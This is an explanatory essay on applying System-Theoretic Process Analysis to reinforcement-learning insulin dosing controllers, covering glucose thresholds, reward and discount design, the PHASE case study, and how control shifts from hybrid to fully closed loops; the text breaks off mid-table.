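# Safety analysis of reinforcement-learning control in closed-loop medical devices

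## Automated insulin delivery and reinforcement learning: the background

A closed-loop medical device measures a bodily variable, computes a treatment from the measurement and delivers that treatment without waiting for approval. Automated insulin delivery treats diabetes this way, with a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and an insulin pump forming a loop that runs day and night. Versions that still need some help from the user have become the standard of care for type 1 diabetes, according to *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025). Engineers have mostly designed the dosing algorithms by hand, but researchers now also produce them by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The purpose of a safety analysis is to determine, before patients depend on such a device, how its doses could hurt someone and what would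 prevent that.

### What too much and too little insulin do

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. *Type 1 Diabetes*, a guide from the US diabetes research institute NIDDK, explains that insulin helps glucose pass from the blood into the body's cells, which burn it for energy. Without insulin, glucose builds up in the blood and the cells don't get enough. People with the disease therefore have to take insulin for life, and the amount they need changes with meals, exercise and infections.

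Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause harm within an hour. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sorts it into three levels. Level 1 is below 70 mg/dL but no lower than 54, and many people in this range feel shaky, sweaty or hungry. Level 2 is below 54 mg/dL, where the brain starts to run short of glucose and the person needs treatment immediately. Level 3 has no glucose threshold. It means that someone is too impaired to recover without another person's help, and it can progress to seizure, coma or death. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* that severe hypoglycaemia can be fatal within six hours. Hypoglycaemia can also kill by causing a fall or a car crash. Some people with long-standing diabetes lose the early symptoms and have confusion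 as their first sign, so they can't be relied on to notice and treat an overdose from a device.

Too little insulin raises blood glucose, which over years injures the eyes, kidneys and nerves. In a large trial that the American Diabetes Association cites, tighter glucose control cut the rates of these complications by 50–76%. Within hours, a body with almost no insulin burns fat instead of glucose and fills the blood with acids called ketones, which is diabetic ketoacidosis. Pump users are at risk because pumps hold only rapid-acting insulin, so no long-acting dose remains if delivery stops. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* reports that ketones appear four to six hours after an interruption. In *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis*, pump failure accounted for 24 of the 306 ketoacidosis admissions to a Norwegian university hospital,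 and forgotten or omitted insulin accounted for 91.

Control engineers usually treat low blood glucose as the greater short-term danger, as *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) does. This is right over a typical afternoon, but a controller that withholds insulin whenever the situation is unclear is not necessarily safe, because a long enough pause in insulin causes a medical emergency.

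Four glucose values recur in this field:

| Glucose | What it marks | Usual goal for most adults |
|---|---|---|
| 54 mg/dL | Below it, level 2 hypoglycaemia | Less than 1% of the time below |
| 70 mg/dL | Bottom of the target range | Less than 4% of the time below |
| 140 mg/dL | Top of the "tight range", 70–140 | No goal in the 2025 US standards |
| 180 mg/dL | Top of the target range | More than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 |

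Time in range is the share of time a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and nearly every study of these devices reports it. Clinicians usually compute it over about two weeks. Because 1% of two weeks is more than three hours, a person could spend three hours below 54 mg/dL in a single night and still meet the goal of less than 1% of time below that level.

### One cycle of the device

The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, typically every five minutes. Glucose in that fluid lags blood glucose by 5–10 minutes, and Bequette and colleagues estimate that noise filtering and similar processing add another 5–10. The algorithm therefore receives a reading that reflects blood glucose from perhaps 15 minutes earlier, a delay long enough to matter after a meal or during a run.

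The algorithm computes a dose from the glucose reading, the recent trend, the record of insulin already given and, in most devices, whatever the user has entered about food. The pump then pushes rapid-acting insulin through a thin tube into the tissue under the skin. Some of this is basal insulin, the small, steady supply that a body needs even without food. The rest comes as boluses, which are larger single doses for meals or for lowering high glucose. According to Bequette and colleagues, a typical basal rate is about one unit an hour, while a large meal may require 15 units at once. The cycle repeats with each new reading, every five minutes or 288 times a day.

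According to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026), insulin from a pump begins to work after 10–15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. A healthy pancreas responds to a meal far faster. The pump can stop delivering insulin, but it cannot remove what it has already delivered, and a device that carries only insulin cannot actively raise glucose. If the dose was too large, the patient has to eat sugar or be given glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose.

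Because insulin acts slowly, every competent dosing algorithm needs to account for insulin on board, which is insulin already delivered that has not yet finished acting. Suppose a user's glucose is 240 mg/dL and the pump gives three units. Half an hour later the reading has barely moved, since the insulin has barely started to act. An algorithm that used only glucose readings would give three more units, then perhaps three more, and all nine would later act together. Subtracting insulin on board when calculating each dose prevents this. No sensor in the loop measures insulin, so the software estimates insulin on board from the dose record and an assumed curve of insulin action. If the tube has slipped out of the skin, the estimate will include insulin that the body never received.

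### Hybrid and fully closed loops

A hybrid closed loop adjusts insulin automatically but still needs the user to announce meals or request meal doses. A fully closed loop works without mandatory announcements of meals or activity. That is the requirement in a new roadmap for the field, on which Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports, and it settles for practical purposes a term that people have used loosely. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, note that some writers apply it to any system without meal announcements, while others reserve it for devices that need no human involvement at all. On the roadmap's wording, a user of a fully closed loop still has work to do:

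| Matter | Hybrid closed loop | Fully closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | Estimate the carbohydrate, announce the meal, request or confirm the dose | No mandatory input |
| Exercise | Announce it, often in advance | No mandatory input |
| Glucose target and settings | Choose them, usually with a clinician | Choose whatever the design leaves open |
| A low in progress | Eat carbohydrate | Eat carbohydrate |
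| Sensor, tube and pump | Replace parts, notice and fix failures | Replace parts, notice and fix failures |

The row on settings leaves out much of the variation between users and devices. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers 8,604 users of one hybrid system. Most had used a target between 100 and 119 mg/dL at some point, but 378 had gone below 90 and 230 had set 180 or more. Devices also differ in the information they need at the start. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that the algorithm in the twiist system uses programmed basal rates and insulin sensitivity factors (how far one unit lowers glucose), whereas the newer MiniMed Vivera algorithm starts from the total daily dose alone.

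Lal and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no manufacturer had clearance for use without meal announcements, though some people with diabetes already run open-source software without them. In October, Isaacs still described current systems as dependent on meal and exercise announcements. By then, Vivera had completed a first small trial that included a phase without them.

One reason to remove meal announcements is that people misjudge carbohydrate or forget to enter it, which makes the dose wrong, as Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. But announcements let the device respond sooner. In the 69 studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, algorithms typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect an unannounced meal. Insulin then takes roughly 75 minutes to reach its peak effect, according to Bequette and colleagues, so the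 response is strongest around 100 to 115 minutes after the first bite. A designer can try to compensate by making the early doses larger, but this leaves more insulin on board if a meal didn't cause the rise in glucose.

### Reinforcement learning, with insulin as the example

Reinforcement learning suits problems in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. Huang and colleagues formulate insulin delivery as such a problem. The "hybrid" in their title refers to a mixture of two control methods, and they aim for a loop that works without meal announcements. At each step the controller receives an **observation**, which consists of the last several glucose readings and insulin doses. The observation leaves out important information, including the food in the stomach, the exercise under way and the true insulin level, so mathematicians call the problem partially observable.

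The controller answers with an **action**, which here is a number *a* between −1 and 1. A formula turns it into a pump rate:

rate = 5 × e^(4(*a* − 1)) units per minute

An action of −1 gives about 0.1 units an hour, an action of 0 gives about 5.5, and an action of 1 gives 300, or five units a minute. Most of the scale covers small doses, which helps learning, but the maximum rate is still available. Five minutes at that rate would deliver 25 units, about a full day of basal insulin for someone who needs one unit an hour.

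Next comes the **reward**, a number that scores the result. Researchers often build it from a clinical risk index for a glucose reading *g*:

risk(*g*) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln *g*)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The risk index is close to zero near 112 mg/dL and just under 8 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rises faster below that range than above it, reaching about 18 at 54 mg/dL and about 11 at 196 mg/dL, which are both 16 mg/dL outside the range. One published reward function uses the negative of this index, scaled to lie between −1 and 0, but assigns −15 to any reading of 40 mg/dL or less. Huang and colleagues judged this reward too lenient between 40 and 70 mg/dL and reshaped it there. Choosing the reward's shape is a clinical judgement because it determines how many hours of high glucose count the same as a few minutes of low glucose during training.

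The **policy** is the rule that turns observations into actions. In recent work it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the policy, records the rewards and shifts the weights towards actions that led to better totals. The total is normally a discounted sum:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In insulin dosing, it determines how much the delayed effects of a dose count during training. If each step lasts five minutes and insulin peaks after 75 minutes, the peak is 15 steps away. Low glucose at that point keeps 86% of its weight in the sum of rewards at γ = 0.99, but only about 21% at γ = 0.9. With the lower value, training will favour doses that score well at first but cause problems later.

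A designer can also measure danger separately from the reward, as a **cost**, such as one point for every reading below 54 mg/dL. Training then seeks the highest expected reward among policies whose expected cost stays under a set limit. This is simpler than searching for the right penalty, because the limit can be stated in clinical terms. But the expected cost is an average over the training runs. If nine simulated patients never go below 54 mg/dL and the tenth spends 10% of the time there, the average is 1%, which meets a limit of 1%.

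Researchers cannot let an untrained policy experiment on patients because its early doses are close to random, so they train it in a simulator. They most often use the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for testing insulin algorithms before human trials. Huang and colleagues describe one study that used more than 2.1 million hours of data, or about 240 years, from 30 simulated patients. Alternatively, offline reinforcement learning fits the policy to existing records from another controller. This requires no live experiments, but the records show only what happened after the doses that controller chose.

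### How marketed controllers differ

Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe three older families of controller. A **proportional-integral-derivative** (PID) controller adds up three terms: how far glucose is from target now, how far it has been off over time, and how fast it is changing. It reacts only after glucose has moved. **Model predictive control** uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different insulin plans, picks the best plan, and recalculates with each new reading. The quality of its doses depends on the quality of the model. **Rule-based** controllers follow rules written by experts. The simplest is the low-glucose suspend found in older pumps, which stops delivery when glucose falls too far. Fuzzy-logic versions blend many graded rules.

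Huang and colleagues note that the FDA has approved both PID and model predictive controllers, and that both run in commercial devices. The CamAPS FX app, for example, runs a model predictive algorithm from Cambridge. Full automation has also been tested without reinforcement learning. Ten years ago, Bequette and colleagues tested a predictive controller that worked without meal announcements.

A neural-network policy is harder for a safety analyst to inspect than a PID or predictive controller. An engineer can break a PID dose into its three terms, or compare a predictive controller's forecast with later glucose readings. A neural-network policy computes a dose using thousands of weights, none of which represents a meal or insulin sensitivity. The designer specifies the reward and the training conditions, and training produces the dosing rule.

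Reinforcement learning does not appear to have reached the market. In September 2026 Al-Dhaleai and colleagues still listed it among methods under investigation. Their example in people is a 16-week study of 15 adults, whose system supported dosing decisions around high-fat meals and exercise rather than controlling a pump by itself. Its absence from the market is hard to confirm because many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, as Lal and colleagues observe. Isaacs mentions neural-network systems in phase 3 trials, but these may not use reinforcement learning, since designers can also train a neural network to forecast glucose or copy an existing controller.

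Such a policy could reach patients in one of two forms. A frozen policy keeps the weights it had when training ended. Its doses still vary from person to person because the observations vary, but the dosing rule stays the same, so earlier test results still describe the device. A policy that keeps learning changes its weights during use and can gradually become a controller that nobody has tested. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues warn that such an algorithm has to stay stable and safe in bodily conditions that its data barely covered, and they call for explicit safety constraints. Many existing devices also adjust to their users, usually by updating a few settings inside a fixed formula.

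Either form would take over decisions that the user now makes. Someone using a hybrid loop knows that lunch was larger than usual or that they plan to go for a run, and adjusts the dose accordingly, though sometimes incorrectly. In a fully closed loop with a learned policy, the dose would depend on the sensor trace and on weights fitted largely to simulated patients. Before a manufacturer makes that change, someone has to show how it could injure a patient.

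## Setting the purpose and boundary of the analysis

Before a safety team can work out how a device could injure someone, it has to decide which outcomes count as harm and which parts and people to examine. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with these decisions. Engineers have used it mostly for aircraft, cars and other machines that depend on software. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to insulin dosing by reinforcement learning. Their case study is a good first draft for a safety team, but parts of it need rewriting before anyone relies on them.

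### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a system and works out how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. If the probability of each event is known, the engineer can use the tree to calculate the probability of the accident. Both methods find important problems in an insulin pump, such as a cracked reservoir or a motor that sticks.

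STPA treats safety as a problem of control. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), an accident happens when nothing in the system keeps its behaviour within safe constraints. This can happen when a part breaks, but also when parts that all work as designed cause harm together. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the ground. *STPA Primer*, an earlier guide to the method, calls such losses component interaction accidents.

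The same thing could happen with insulin. Suppose a user's glucose is drifting low and they eat four glucose tablets. Their glucose climbs quickly, and the sensor trace resembles the start of a meal. A policy that learned to handle unannounced meals gives a meal-sized dose, and an hour later the user is low again, with more insulin on board than before. An engineer who checked the sensor, policy and pump separately would find no failure, because the sensor reading was accurate, the policy gave the kind of dose that had earned high rewards in training, and the pump delivered that dose.

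Leveson and Thomas explain why the older methods struggle here. Studying parts separately works if they act independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. In a closed-loop device, however, each dose changes the glucose reading that the next dose depends on. Fault-tree probabilities also require events that happen at random with a stable frequency. Pump motor failures may fit that description, but a frozen policy responds to its inputs in a fixed way. Its risk depends on how often daily life produces inputs that it handles badly, and nobody knows that frequency before people use the device.

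According to 2018 slides on the website of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), fault trees cover dangerous failures, FMEA also covers harmless ones, and STPA also covers dangers that involve no failure.

Leveson and Thomas go further, claiming that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and they deliberately left references out of their handbook, referring readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. The argument from feedback loops holds without that claim. STPA examines worst cases but does not estimate how often they will occur, a limitation that matters to manufacturers.

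Many engineers combine STPA with another method. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components. In 17 of them, the researchers modified STPA or combined it with another method, in one case fault tree analysis. For an insulin device, it would make sense to use fault trees for the pump hardware and STPA for the whole loop.

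### The four steps

| Step | What the team produces | Example for an insulin device |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | The losses to prevent, the analysis boundary and the hazards | Loss: the user dies or suffers an injury |
| 2. Model the control structure | A diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback | The policy sets the pump rate, and the sensor returns glucose readings |
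| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | The contexts in which each action would lead to a hazard | The policy raises the rate after the user has eaten sugar to treat a low |
| 4. Identify loss scenarios | The reasons why this could happen | Training contained few rises caused by glucose tablets |

*RL-STPA* (2026), which reinterprets these steps for neural-network policies, counts writing safety requirements as a fifth.

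A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant. Its engineers can't control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard. For an insulin user, very low glucose is the hazard. The designer can't control whether the user is driving on a motorway at the time, which could turn the hazard into a death.

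In the third step, the team checks each control action against four possibilities:

- Someone or something fails to provide the action when the situation requires it.
- Someone or something provides it when it will do harm, or provides too much or too little.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each entry has to include a context. Three units of insulin may be right after lunch and dangerous before a run, so "the policy gives three units" does not by itself describe an unsafe control action. The fourth step is then to look for causes, including reasons a correct command might have no effect, such as a tube that has slipped out of the skin.

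The amount of work is manageable. Leveson and Thomas describe a team of eight at a large company who analysed a new automated manufacturing process in three weeks, using about 300 person-hours. Only the facilitator knew the method beforehand.

### The insulin case study

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA into Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which they first posted in October 2024 and have since revised. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but widens the losses to include social harms, such as loss of privacy. It also allows for a component that controls others in one setting and is controlled in another, and it adds loss scenarios in which retraining or an update changes a system faster than its safeguards change. They developed PHASE on three cases: a warning model for sepsis in premature infants, a reinforcement-learning controller for insulin, and an image generator.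 They have also tried it with graduate students and in workshops. These trials show that people can follow the method, but they don't show whether devices analysed with it harm fewer patients.

For the insulin case, the lead author worked with two reinforcement-learning experts from February to August 2023. One of them had developed insulin-dosing algorithms and had worked extensively with physicians. The team listed everyone with a stake in the device, from the patient and caregiver to the sensor manufacturer, the regulator and the provincial government that might subsidise it. From what these people value, the team drew four losses:

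- loss of life, or injury
- loss of quality of life, including comfort and autonomy
- loss of efficiency
- loss of money

The team then carried out three analyses, each with its own boundary.

| | The device in operation | The design of the policy | Use in patient care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Deliver the right dose at the right time | Train a policy that performs well in simulation | Prescribe, manage and monitor treatment, with the family's help |
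| Hazards | The device gives a larger dose than needed, or a smaller one | The policy does the same in simulation | The physician misdiagnoses the patient, or cannot monitor them |
| Main controllers | Policy, pump and sensor | Developer, with advice from a doctor | Physician, caregiver and device |
| Example of an unsafe control action | The policy sets too large a dose | The developer specifies the wrong reward | The physician prescribes the device to an unsuitable patient |

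In the operational analysis, the team examined four control actions. The policy sets the amount of insulin and the time of delivery, the pump delivers the insulin, and the sensor monitors glucose. From these the team derived 17 unsafe control actions, nearly all of which involve too much or too little insulin. Examples are a policy that sets too large a dose or delays one, a pump that delivers at the wrong time or not at all, and a sensor that gives the policy inaccurate readings.

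The team found seven loss scenarios that could explain these actions. Three involve the sensor, which may break, supply faulty observations, or sample more or less often than the rest of the system is designed for. Two involve the pump, which may have damaged parts or a controller that is poorly matched to the policy's commands. The other two are a poorly designed or trained learning algorithm and a poorly designed reward.

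Some details would need correcting before another team reused this material. For example, monitoring glucose is feedback rather than a control action, because the sensor sends readings to the policy and does not control anything. Leveson and Thomas say that such mix-ups seldom change the results, since a team that misses a problem in the third step will usually find it in the fourth.

More importantly, the team linked every hazard to all four losses in all three analyses. Leveson and Thomas intend these links to rank results, so that a team can deal with threats to life first. If every hazard is linked to every loss, the links give no ranking, and a dose that could kill someone overnight gets the same priority as one that wastes money. In the sepsis case, by contrast, the authors distinguished between losses, for instance by linking an undersized training dataset to lost time and lower quality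 but not to loss of life.

An analyst who studies only the working device, as in the operational analysis, can list "badly designed reward" as a cause but can't tell what the developer got wrong. The team suggested some possible mistakes in the design analysis. The reward might favour quick drops in glucose over long-term health, or the training environment might leave out some groups of patients. The developer might also omit an important bodily signal from the policy's inputs or evaluate the policy too early.

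Of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, 29 covered only the system in operation, although a machine-learning failure may originate in the model's data, structure or training. Most of those papers concern vehicles, ships and robots, and the only health-care system among them is an e-health service. When Qi and colleagues extended STPA to a reinforcement-learning system for emergency braking, they also modelled the developer who writes the reward and builds the simulated scenarios, much as Rismani and colleagues did for insulin.

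### What a clear locus of control makes easier

When the insulin device is operating, control shifts from people to an algorithm that adjusts the amount of insulin. The main argument Rismani and colleagues draw from this case is that the "clear locus of control" made it possible to reason explicitly about the hazards of the device's decisions.

They contrast this with the image generator, which people can use for almost anything. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard, so they narrowed the analysis to a filmmaker who uses the tool to make a storyboard for a client. They could then name the points where someone might stop a false or harmful image from spreading: the prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish. Choosing one use out of many made the case manageable, whereas an insulin controller has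 only one use to begin with.

The argument is sound but incomplete. The policy produces one number every five minutes, and that number can be too high, too low or badly timed, so a team can write a short list of hazards and have reason to think it nearly complete. A narrow action makes STPA easier to apply, but the method does not require one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 paper, applies STPA to the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

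An analyst who knows that the policy sets the dose still does not know which dose it will set. Suppose the policy receives the past hour of data, which is 12 glucose readings and 12 doses. Sorting each of those 24 numbers into only ten bands gives 10²⁴ possible inputs. Most would never occur in a living person, but far too many remain to test one by one. An engineer cannot work out the dose by reading the weights either. The people whom Rismani and colleagues consulted across their cases said that they had little insight into, or control over, what a model learns, and the researchers concluded that a boundary around the model alone is of limited use.

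Specifying what the policy controls helps a team state hazards and assign responsibility for them. For example, the team can write the hazard "the policy gives a meal-sized dose after the user has treated a low", then test whether a particular policy would do this. Limiting the policy's action to a single number also allows separate software to cap that number, whatever the policy computes.

A second weakness is that the operational analysis found no unsafe control actions with directly social or ethical risks, which is poor evidence that none exist. The authors state that they did not consider operational settings, because reinforcement-learning insulin delivery was still at the research stage and they wanted to see whether STPA could handle such a system. Their model of the working device also treats the patient as someone who receives insulin and supplies glucose readings, so the analysis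 was unlikely to reveal social problems.

Users of today's hybrid loops choose their own glucose targets, and some choose very high or very low ones. If a developer builds a single target into the reward, users lose that choice. Even if every dose were medically reasonable, they would lose some autonomy, which the team had included in its list of losses. The other two analyses do include social problems, such as training that leaves out some groups of patients and physicians who avoid recommending a device that would help.

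Rismani and colleagues argue that separate analyses need not lose sight of the whole, because shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries and let a team follow a hazard from one into another. This works where the team has drawn the connection. For example, insulin delivery by the device appears in both the operational analysis and the patient-care analysis, so a team can trace an overdose from the pump to the caregiver who should notice it. The connection back to the design is weaker. In the written account, a doctor advises the developer, but the account doesn't describe how data on the doses given to real users would reach the developer. If the policy regularly overdosed one group of patients, the person able to retrain it might not find out.

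The authors also concede that an analyst's views shape the result, and that a careless analyst can leave out the social elements. They recommend that several analysts, preferably chosen for their different backgrounds, compare their lists. The different backgrounds probably matter more than the number of analysts. Two of the three people on the insulin team were experts in reinforcement learning. A third such expert would probably have noticed much the same things, while someone who had worn a pump for ten years would probably have raised the question of targets in the first meeting.

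### The analysis boundary and the operating limits

In this work, "boundary" can mean either the analysis boundary or the controller's operating limits, and confusing the two is dangerous. The analysis boundary encloses the parts and people whose control over a hazard the team examines. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, notes in its STPA glossary that this boundary is defined for the analysis and need not follow a physical edge. It can include only part of a company, or it can include a parent asleep in the next room. The operating limits specify the patients, conditions and doses for which the learned controller is allowed to act.

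| | Analysis boundary | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the team examine? | When may the policy set the dose? |
| Who decides | The safety team | The manufacturer, with clinicians and the regulator |
| Example | Device, user, caregivers, clinic, developer | Adults with type 1 diabetes who are not pregnant, up to a set dose per hour |
| Effect of narrowing it | The list of hazards gets shorter | The policy has fewer opportunities to do harm |

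Narrowing the operating limits can make patients safer, although fewer of them benefit. If the team narrows the analysis boundary instead, the excluded hazards remain but go unexamined, so nobody is safer.

A manufacturer might reasonably set operating limits that exclude a user who has a stomach illness and can't keep food down, so that the device has to return to a simpler fallback mode. This user still belongs inside the analysis boundary, because the team has to ask how a device that requires no announcements would recognise the illness, and whether the fallback mode gives a sick person enough insulin to prevent ketoacidosis.

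The case study shows the same dependence. One of its unsafe control actions is a physician prescribing the device to an unsuitable patient, but physicians cannot identify unsuitable patients until someone has set the operating limits.

### Turning "a larger dose than needed" into a measurable state

The two operational hazards in the case study are easy to understand but hard to apply. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. The word "needed" causes the same problem, because two engineers could watch the same simulated night and disagree about whether the device gave more insulin than the patient needed.

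Leveson and Thomas accept "wrong dose" as a hazard in radiation therapy, which they define as a dose wrong in amount, location or timing. But a radiotherapy patient has a prescription, and staff can compare the delivered dose with it. In a fully closed loop, nobody writes down the correct dose in advance. The policy's output is the only prescription, so the team needs a standard from outside the policy to judge the dose.

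The patient's body can provide one. A rough projection of where glucose is heading is:

projected glucose = current glucose + rise still to come from food − (extra insulin on board × sensitivity factor)

Suppose a user at 120 mg/dL has a sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit and two units of extra insulin, meaning insulin on board beyond the basal supply. If they have eaten nothing, their projected glucose is 120 − 80 = 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. If they have just eaten something that will raise their glucose by 90 mg/dL, the projection is 130 mg/dL, which is safe. The amount of extra insulin is the same in both cases, so it cannot define the hazard.

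The projection ignores timing, so it can miss a low that occurs when insulin acts faster than food is absorbed, even if the final glucose value is acceptable. A better test is to pause a simulated patient at any moment, stop the pump, add no more food and run the simulation forward. If glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, the patient was already in the hazardous state at the pause, because the device could no longer prevent the low by withholding insulin.

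"A smaller dose than needed" has to be split in two, because a near-total lack of insulin and a slight shortage do harm on very different timescales. The thresholds below are examples, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Wording in the case study | Measurable state | Time to serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dose than needed | Insulin already on board will take glucose below 54 mg/dL unless someone gives carbohydrate or glucagon | Minutes to hours |
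| Smaller dose than needed | Almost no insulin has reached the body for three hours | Hours |
| Smaller dose than needed | Glucose has been above 180 mg/dL for more than 30% of the past two weeks | Years |

Three hours leaves some time to act before ketones appear. Above 30%, the usual goal for time in range is out of reach.

The descriptions of these states don't name the policy, the pump or the sensor. The handbook advises this because naming a part in a hazard makes the team more likely to overlook other causes. A bad policy could cause the first state, but so could a user who requests an extra dose by hand or goes for an unplanned run. Each state also converts directly into a safety constraint. The first becomes "insulin on board must not reach a level that will take glucose below 54 mg/dL". Leveson and Thomas recommend a second kind of constraint for when the first one fails. Here it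 would be "if it does reach that level, the system must detect this and someone must give carbohydrate or glucagon in time".

The first state is easier to measure in a simulator than in a person, because the simulator holds the true amounts of food and insulin. A real device has only an estimate of insulin on board and no record of a meal unless the user announces it. Glucose readings alone will also miss some cases. A user who feels shaky at 72 mg/dL and drinks some juice may never drop below 54, even though the hazard was present. A study in people would therefore have to record both lows and the carbohydrate users eat to stop them.

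### Deciding what goes inside

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the analysis boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. This suggests a practical test for a clearly stated hazard, which is to ask whether something inside the boundary can prevent it.

A boundary around the device alone is partly adequate for the first hazard, because the policy can give less insulin. Once the insulin is in the body, however, only carbohydrate or glucagon will help, and a person has to supply them. The boundary is less adequate for the second hazard. If the tube slips out at midnight, the policy can keep commanding insulin, but none will arrive until someone replaces the tube. The user and any caregivers therefore belong inside the boundary. The developer and the clinic belong inside too, because the user can't correct a policy that gives poor doses to a group of patients missing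 from its training, but the developer can retrain it and the clinic can decline to prescribe it.

PHASE's guideline also lets the amount of information available to the analyst influence the boundary, a criterion that deserves some suspicion. It is understandable in academic research, but manufacturers keep many dosing algorithms secret, and a hospital that followed the guideline could end up excluding the algorithm from its own safety analysis. The hospital would do better to keep the algorithm inside the boundary and record that nobody there has examined it.

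The test is also too easy to pass, because a wide enough boundary will always contain somebody who could in theory have prevented the harm. A parent could treat a child's low blood glucose at three in the morning, but only if an alarm wakes them in time to act. For each hazard, the team should therefore name the person or component that would prevent it, the action they would take and the information that would prompt that action. If the team can't name all three, the hazard has no control yet.

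## Mapping who controls insulin before and after the shift

A safety team needs the control structure from STPA's second step before it can name who would prevent each hazard. In this diagram, controllers sit above the things they control, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller also has a process model, which is its understanding of what it controls. This is a set of beliefs in a person and a set of estimates and assumptions in software, such as the figure for insulin on board. A controller with a wrong process model can follow its rules perfectly and still give a harmful command.

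In their guideline, Rismani and colleagues divide the process model into the controller's goal, the actions it can take, the information it receives in real time and its broader understanding of the process. They treat the patient as passive, which is unrealistic even for a fully closed loop because the patient can still eat, disconnect the pump or leave an expired sensor in place.

The team should draw the control structure twice, once for the hybrid loop in use now and once for the learned controller. Comparing the two drawings shows which safeguards the change would remove.

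### Two control structures

*What training and support do people need* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025) details how users of one hybrid system share control of insulin with Control-IQ, the algorithm in a Tandem pump. The algorithm forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and can adjust basal insulin every five minutes. It increases basal insulin when the forecast exceeds 160 mg/dL, reduces it when the forecast falls below about 113, and suspends it at 70. If the forecast exceeds 180, the algorithm can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. The user supplies the basal rates, correction factors and carbohydrate ratios, announces meals, and can switch on a sleep or exercise mode.

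The last column of this table lists beliefs and assumptions that could be false, because the team will need them when it looks for hazards.

| Hybrid loop | Can command | Receives | Belief or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Meal doses, extra corrections, modes, settings, return to manual control | Glucose, trend, alarms, a figure for active insulin | The device will deal with the rest |
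| Caregiver | The same for a young child, plus food and glucagon | Alarms, the child's own account | An alarm will wake someone |
| Clinician | Prescription, basal rates, ratios, correction factors | Uploaded data, the patient's account | The record shows what the patient ate |
| Manufacturer | Algorithm, dose limits, alarms, training material | Complaints, incident reports, shared data | Users follow the manual |
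| Dosing algorithm | Pump rate, automatic corrections, suspension | Glucose, past doses, announced meals, modes | Announced food is real food |
| Sensor | Nothing | An electrical signal from under the skin | The calibration still holds |
| Pump | Movement of insulin into the tube | Dose commands, signs of a blockage | Insulin that left the pump entered the body |

For the second drawing, assume a frozen policy that receives only glucose readings and past doses.

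| Fully closed loop | Change in commands | Change in information | New belief or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Loses meal doses and routine corrections | Sees a dose only after delivery, if at all | The device has detected the meal |
| Caregiver | Loses the same, keeps food and glucagon | May get an alarm without the events behind it | No alarm means no problem |
| Clinician | Loses ratios and factors, keeps the prescription | Sees doses but no reasons for them | Good averages mean good doses |
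| Manufacturer | Gains the reward and the training conditions | Needs dose records from users | Simulated patients resemble real ones |
| Policy | Gains every routine dose | Loses announcements | The recent trace reveals food, exercise and illness |
| Sensor and pump | None | None | As before, but with fewer people checking |

Lawton and colleagues interviewed 22 Control-IQ users, most of whom described a long period in which study staff repeatedly corrected their settings before the system worked well. A neural-network policy may have no such settings, in which case clinicians would lose this way of fixing an individual patient's doses.

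The same comparison, decision by decision:

| Decision | Holder in the hybrid loop (Control-IQ) | Holder in the fully closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Basal rate | Patient and clinician set it, algorithm adjusts it | Policy |
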